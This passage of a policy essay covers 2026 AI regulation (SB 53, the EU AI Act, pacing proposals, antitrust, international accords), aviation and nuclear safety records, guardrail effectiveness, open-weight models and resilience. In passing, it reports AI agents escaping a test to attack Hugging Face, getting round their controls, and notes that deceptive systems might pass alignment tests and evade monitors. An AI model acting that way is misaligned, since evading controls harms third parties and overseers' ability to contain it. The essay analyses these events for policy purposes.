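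The American laws mostly make companies follow their own written commitments. This is useful because without SB 53 a safety framework is a promise that the company owes to no one in particular. But companies still write their own frameworks. If a large developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway.

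### Would the laws have caught the July attack?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one through stolen or altered model weights and the other through loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. None of these happened at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got round their controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI and whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk.

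A deadline would hardly have helped in OpenAI's case anyway, because reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the attack to its own agents, then told the public within about a day. Google knew about Gemini's intrusions for more than a month before disclosing them, so a short deadline would have been useful there. But under California's definition Google may have had nothing to report, since the incident seems to have hurt nobody.

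European law is broader. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand changes and restrict their access to the market. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

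The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this leaves the Commission with no authority over the hacking incidents. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend its test to take place in the real world, and a court would have to decide whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

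The argument is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack, so OpenAI would find it harder to describe it as a product still in development. If the exemption does protect tests of unreleased models, the strictest AI law in the world does not cover the setting in which the most serious known incident began. Legislators sensibly wanted to spare researchers paperwork for models that might never be released, but they assumed that a model being tested in a laboratory would stay there.

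### The argument over a federal law

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill that pledge. Under the accord, a company can choose the auditor and the terms.

Amodei asked for much more in June 2026, when he said the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, repeated the request in September and called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, according to Berkowitz. No federal statute required such tests at the time. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge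 state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, calls Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead (Fortune, 2026).

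Whether queues form depends mostly on staffing. Suppose five companies each submit five models a year and a review takes one team six weeks. Each team could complete between eight and nine reviews a year, so three teams could handle all 25 models. The six-week delay is a real drawback, though OpenAI and Anthropic have each voluntarily accepted delays of about that length. Hiring the teams would probably be harder than paying for them, because people who can judge a frontier model's safety can earn far more by building one.

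Requiring a licence to release a model would also come too late to prevent some of the worst dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, started inside a test. A regulator would need some authority over training and internal use, which companies will resist more strongly than a check on finished products.

### Amodei's three steps

Inspection and law can make each developer more careful, but all of them may still be moving too fast. That is the case for pacing, the deliberate slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. "Pacing the Frontier" was already the name of a letter from July 2026 in favour of slowing AI development when he adopted the phrase for his plan. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

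1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

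Inspection comes first because the other steps depend on it. Companies need somebody who can tell them whether their rivals are slowing down too.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying them for signs of misalignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in current models. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

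Altman and Elon Musk both supported the call for pacing. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". Others suspected Amodei's motives, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused him of wanting to end open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Limits on progress tend to favour whoever is ahead when they begin, which is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write them.

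### How much time a lead can buy

If only one group of countries slows AI development, rivals elsewhere can catch up. Suppose the leading companies cut their pace to a fraction r of its former level for T months, while a rival carries on as before. The leaders make rT months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain (1 − r)T months for safety work, but the rival also catches up by (1 − r)T months.

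If the leader is nine months ahead and slows to half its normal speed, the rival catches up after 18 months, and safety researchers have gained nine months. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but gives them the same nine months in total. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely longer than a year, so it could hardly provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for unless something slows China as well.

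If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might too. Heck wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for developers there to keep up their pace. Followers also learn from leaders by reading their research and training on their models' outputs, so they may slow down when there is less to copy. A smaller American lead may also be acceptable if the alternative is losing control of the technology. But Amodei promises time for safety without giving up America's lead, which is possible only if China slows down as well.

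### Antitrust and verification

Competitors who agree to produce less are normally breaking the law, whatever their reasons. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that antitrust law might rule out an agreed pause before anyone considers how to design one. On 18 September, within days of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

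The claim looks weak on the public facts, because several people can say the same thing without having made an agreement, and each company can lawfully slow down alone. It may still discourage executives from discussing anything more specific with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

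Altman is right about testing, monitoring and most other precautions, which a company can adopt without asking its rivals. But companies would have to agree with each other on a common limit on the pace of development. The cleanest solution is for Congress to set that limit by statute, so that they don't need an agreement. Meanwhile, guidance could clarify which safety information they may share.

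Even when a limit is lawful, compliance with it has to be verified. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

METR's November assessment shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on the growth of capability itself. Bot Mutiny reports METR's central estimate that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If an agreement had allowed no more than twice the earlier rate, inspectors who had spent eleven weeks inside the company could not have said with confidence whether it was complying.

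A limit on the computing used in a training run would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and hours. It would also be cruder, since better methods get more ability out of the same chips, but a workable agreement might have to accept that. Cotra's warning about verification applies much more to standards that require a model to be safe than to a rule that a data centre must stand idle.

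### What governments have promised each other

The international efforts of late 2026 have produced a lot of language about human control but no requirement that any developer slow down.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

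The other two initiatives are proposals. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but he cannot make any country join it.

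The Toda Peace Institute thinks Amodei's emphasis on democracies is too narrow for risks of the size he describes. It proposes a UN process on verification that draws on arms control, and eventually an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Enemies have inspected each other's weapons under arms control agreements, but those agreements took years to negotiate and usually covered objects that stayed in place and did not improve by themselves during the talks.

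The United States and China matter most. In September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

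The incident channel is the most practical of these measures, although neither country has to use it. In July it took days to find out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though the two companies were in touch. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, officials on both sides would have had to work out quickly whether the attack was accidental or deliberate.

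## Whether guardrails would lower the risk

Inspection, laws and slower development are worthwhile only if they make a catastrophe less likely. People who argue about AI risk focus mostly on whether the danger is real, and often assume that safety measures would reduce it. That assumption is harder to test, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a filter or a monitor has prevented, the way a hospital can count infections before and after its surgeons start washing their hands.

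A longer record without a catastrophe would not help much in judging whether guardrails work. Suppose effective guardrails would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.8 per cent if the guardrails work and 99 per cent if they do nothing. It would take about 370 such years in a row for the evidence to favour effective guardrails over useless ones by 20 to 1, and by then AI systems would have little in common with those of the first year.

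Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can study other dangerous industries with longer records and test whether AI safeguards prevent the smaller failures that would probably come before a catastrophe.

### The record of aviation and nuclear power

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five per million ten years later (Werfelman, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, only 31 in the past ten years. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. That is about 200 times lower than the 1959 rate, although IATA's figure also covers propeller aircraft.

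The worst accidents have been the hardest to eliminate. According to ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Boeing and Airbus leave that crash out of their statistics for now because investigators have not yet classified its cause. If experts can disagree about how many airliners crashed in a year, counts of AI incidents will be much less reliable.

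Nuclear power has had far fewer disasters. By the usual count, power reactors have had three severe accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The last two are the only accidents rated at the top of the International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level scale. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so there has been one severe accident per 6,700 reactor-years or so. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the rate of core damage to about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

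Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. If they happened at random, the record would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 2,300 and one in 32,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000, is within that range. So after some seventy years of nuclear power, we can't tell from the accident record alone whether the world's reactors meet it.

Aviation has enough accidents to show a real improvement in safety, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from regulation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) credits effective regulation, a strong safety culture, better training and new technology, but gives numbers only for technology. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets, which have electronic cockpit displays, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. Fourth-generation jets, whose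 computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, had 0.04. Both kinds flew in the same years under much the same rules, so the difference is fairly good evidence that design matters. However, it may partly reflect which airlines can afford new aircraft, and Airbus has an interest in the finding, since its planes made 79 per cent of the fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Regulation and technology are also hard to separate because regulators often require the technology. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground became 87 per cent less common between the second and third generations of aircraft. Airbus attributes this to better navigation displays and to systems that warn pilots about terrain. Regulators made those systems compulsory, and some airlines would presumably not have bought them otherwise.

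Countries score an average of 69 per cent in ICAO's audits of how well they oversee aviation safety. The most common weaknesses include failing to resolve known problems and having too few qualified inspectors, and AI policy has similar weaknesses. Flying has still become very safe. This could mean that oversight matters less than its supporters think, or that even patchy oversight does a lot of good.

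Aviation may differ from AI most in that it learned from a steady supply of accidents. Of the 306 jet accidents that Boeing records for 2016 to 2025, 275 killed nobody, so investigators had about nine non-fatal accidents to study for each fatal one. Werfelman also describes confidential systems through which aviation workers report mistakes and near misses.

AI developers could learn in the same way from disasters at California's threshold. The fatal jet accidents of the past decade killed 38 people on average, not far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53. A disaster of that size would be terrible, but society would survive and could investigate it. Nobody could learn from an accident that caused extinction, and discovering a safeguard's flaw through a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be appalling. For harms this large, aviation's record supports guardrails only if small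 AI failures resemble large ones closely enough for developers to learn from the small ones how to prevent the large ones.

### How well AI safeguards perform so far

The evidence up to December 2025 was mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that researchers had improved safeguards but fundamental limitations remained. Attacks on leading models became less successful between May 2024 and August 2025, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded at a relatively high rate. It was too early to say whether the new laws had reduced harm. There was little evidence about how safeguards performed in ordinary use, partly because companies differ so much in what they disclose.

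Results from 2026 are better. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's normal safeguards made the company's models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, and Astra resisted far more jailbreaks than its predecessor. Testing the claim requires comparisons like these, either with and without a safeguard or between a weaker and a stronger one, though these concern small failures. However, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited abilities rather than to guardrails.

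A safeguard can also prevent most small failures while reducing the risk of catastrophe much less. Suppose 99 per cent of harmful requests come from casual users and a filter stops all of them, while 1 per cent come from experts and the filter stops half. The filter stops 99.5 per cent of harmful requests, but if only the experts could cause a catastrophe, it reduces that risk by half. Monitoring of AI agents may have the same limitation, since the agents most able to cause a disaster are probably also the best at evading monitors.

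Even halving the risk would be very worthwhile. Test results like these make it likely that safeguards prevent some serious harm, but the results can't show how much catastrophic risk is left. To find out, testers would have to concentrate on the most capable attackers and agents, and companies would have to publish how often safeguards fail in real use.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only on hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. The developer can check each request, block the answer, watch for patterns of misuse and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately. The developer then cannot filter requests or answers, record what the user does or recall the copies.

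Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests. But Bengio and colleagues explain that users can undo this by training the model further on harmful examples, and can delete any filtering code that comes with it. If researchers discover a flaw, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Websites that distribute the models can remove dangerous ones, which deters casual users more than determined ones. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models.

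Open-weight models limit what filters on hosted models can achieve, because people blocked by the filters can switch to them. Suppose 100 people would do serious harm with help from the best hosted model, and its filters stop 90 of them. Those 90 then switch to the best open-weight model, which gives them some fraction of the chance of success they would have had with the hosted one.

| Chance of success with the open-weight model, compared with the hosted one | People who succeed | Harm prevented by the filters |
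|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% |
| 30% | 37 | 63% |
| 60% | 64 | 36% |
| 90% | 91 | 9% |

At the end of 2025, the best hosted models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on major tests, and the gap had narrowed. Filters on a hosted model may therefore protect society from a new ability for months, after which an open-weight model may offer that ability to everyone. Those months are still useful if defenders use them to repair software or stockpile medicines. Theft of a hosted model's weights could end the protection at once, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025.

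Developers can make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, models filtered this way resisted later harmful training ten times as well as models with defences added afterwards. Filtering works better for a broad field, such as virology, than for a narrow behaviour, and it can make the model less useful to honest scientists. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models stayed below its High thresholds even after its researchers had trained them for harm. That is probably the right test for an open-weight release, because the developer should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

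A common standard for releasing weights is the marginal risk that each new model adds, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 5 per cent to the existing risk, the total rises by 63 per cent, even though every developer can say that its own contribution was minor.

Banning open-weight models would have drawbacks. Researchers use them to study how AI works, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to another company, and people in poorer countries can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack because the guardrails on commercial models had blocked its requests for help.

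Open-weight models could also provide one of the best tests of whether guardrails work. When an open-weight model matches the abilities of a well-guarded hosted model, anyone can use those abilities without filters. If serious misuse then rises sharply, the filters had been holding it back. If little changes, either the filters weren't preventing much or few people wanted to do serious harm.

### The climber and the chalk

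The objection so far is that guardrails may do too little. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that guardrails could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling, so giving it to her means she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

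Two of the three philosophers also wrote *AI Survival Stories*, with its similar example of a technology that saves a city and leads to extinction ten years later. The argument behind the climber story is more general and has four premises:

1. AI will at some point have a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
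3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They don't object to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

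This example uses invented numbers to show when the argument works. Suppose a first failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the death toll rises by 20 per cent with each year of delay. The table gives the expected deaths from the first failure within each period, counting zero deaths if no failure occurs.

| Chance of failure each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | With no time limit |
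|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,500 | 12,400 | 12,500 |
| 25% | 10,200 | 16,300 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 700 | 2,400 | Grows without limit |

With no time limit, failure is certain eventually, and halving the yearly chance from 50 to 25 per cent doubles the expected deaths. Over five years, the same improvement helps slightly, because it leaves a 24 per cent chance of no failure. Very good safety measures help a great deal over both five and ten years. The argument is therefore most convincing when safety measures are mediocre and the time horizon is very long.

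The philosophers doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than danger. They argue that every safety measure depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if AI helps defenders as much as attackers, one brief lapse may be enough to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can last forever, but weaker reasons to reject guardrails that would provide ten safer years, in which researchers might learn something that lowers the risk.

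The table also counts only the first failure. That makes sense for a climber, whose fall ends the climb, but AI development may continue after a disaster. If it continued for ten years, with a new chance of failure each year, the expected deaths would be about 130,000 at a yearly chance of 50 per cent and 65,000 at 25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues say that repetition makes no difference, because chalk that is bad for one climb is bad for every climb, but they leave out the number of falls, which better safety reduces.

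An early failure does good only if it persuades people to stop or to become much more careful. The summer of 2026 offers some evidence, although nobody died. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work for a few weeks, improved its monitoring, and then released a more powerful model. If a larger accident led to lasting limits on AI, that would support the philosophers' argument. If companies kept responding as they did in 2026, letting small failures happen would kill people and achieve very little.

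The premise that safety measures make AI more powerful is plausible for some measures. OpenAI released Astra two days after placing it in the highest category for cybersecurity, because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Without them, it might not have released the model. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and progress faster. But other safety measures, such as shelving a model or slowing its training, limit how powerful AI becomes. The argument therefore supports combining safeguards with limits on capability, and being suspicious of a company that cites every new safeguard as a reason to go faster.

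### Preparing for guardrails to fail

The philosophers accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because they make a fall less likely and let the climber slow herself if she does fall. Preparing society to withstand AI disasters has a similar appeal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI models is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on keeping dangerous abilities away from people.

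*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case two years earlier, pointing out that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on the capabilities themselves and who can use them. Resilience means that society can resist a shock, keep essential services going, recover and adapt. Bengio and colleagues give examples for the two main kinds of misuse:

- Against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health services can watch for early signs of an outbreak, and governments can stockpile vaccines and antibiotics.
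- Against cyberattacks, organisations can divide their networks so that an intruder reaches only one part, and keep backups offline so that they can rebuild their systems without paying a ransom.

Resilience measures have the great advantage of depending much less on where the danger comes from. Vaccines work equally well whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Resilience also tends to fail for different reasons than guardrails do. A deceptive AI system might pass an alignment test and evade the monitors, but that would not use up a stockpile of antibiotics. If guardrails halve the number of disasters and resilience halves the damage from each, the total harm falls by three-quarters.

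There is even less evidence that resilience works against AI risks than there is for safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe the efforts so far as uneven and largely untested, and most of their examples come from disasters unrelated to AI. Preparation can also fail in unexpected places. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail.

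The claim that resilience is neglected is easier to support. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, which could change the comparison if enough of the money goes to resilience. Everyone benefits from a resilient society whether or not they helped pay for it, so companies have little reason to invest in it, just as they have too little reason to invest in guardrails.

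Meanwhile, resilience may be getting worse. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can safeguard against the risks. This is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety is a major reason why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If an electricity company depends on AI to run its network, an attack on that AI or a fault in it could do damage that was impossible before.

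Resilience cannot replace guardrails in the most extreme catastrophes, because recovery requires survivors, and backups are of little use if AI systems keep attacking the people who try to restore them. Some defensive research could also help attackers, since a tool that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. For harm at California's threshold, Kapoor and colleagues have a strong case that another million dollars would do more good in hospitals and power companies than in AI laboratories. Exercises could test this by measuring how much the money speeds up a hospital's recovery from a simulated attack, and comparing that with what the same amount achieves when spent on better filters.

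### What strict rules could cost

Other critics accept that guardrails might prevent some harm but think strict ones would cause more harm than they prevent, by concentrating power, delaying benefits or making the wrong measures permanent.

The worry that guardrails would concentrate power in the largest companies is reasonable. Monitoring, outside evaluators and safety documentation cost a large company a small part of its revenue, but the same expenses could keep a new competitor out of the market. Developers of open-weight models could not meet a requirement to monitor users, however much they spent. The usual reply is to put the heaviest duties only on the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold of $500 million. This protects small companies but doesn't stop the largest ones from influencing the rules. The critics would have a strong case if the number of frontier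 developers fell soon after strict rules took effect and the ones that left blamed compliance costs.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. Each year that a safer technology stays off the road, people die in crashes it would have prevented. These deaths are as hard to see as the catastrophes that a guardrail prevents, so a regulator who hears only about the technology's accidents will tend to be too strict.

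However, slower development of frontier models may delay the benefits less than people assume. Kapoor and colleagues note that someone could reasonably argue that the obstacle in medicine is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. If so, delaying a model's training by a few months would hardly change when patients get a new drug, and faster trials would help them more. This argument fails in fields where people can use a new ability immediately, such as software, including software that defends against attacks. Researchers could measure the difference by following promising discoveries made with AI and recording what delayed each one.

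Legislators may also choose the wrong measures and then find them hard to remove. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the safety practices now emerging in frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so it could give legal force to some of those practices before anyone knows whether they work.

Aviation suggests that a field's idea of safety can change a great deal. According to Airbus, the industry first concentrated on the reliability of the aircraft, began to take human error seriously in the 1970s, and turned in the 1990s to how airlines and other organisations manage risk. If a 1965 law had defined safety purely as sound engineering, it would have left out most of this. It would still have been better than no law, provided that legislators could change it.

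AI rules could have an expiry date to prompt legislators to review the evidence before renewing them. They could also require companies to report failures and near misses, which would be useful even if the rest of the law turned out to be mistaken. Critics would have much less reason to fear entrenchment if legislators dropped measures that the reports showed to be useless. But they would be right if legislators renewed every rule without checking the evidence, because companies would then keep paying for safeguards that don't work.
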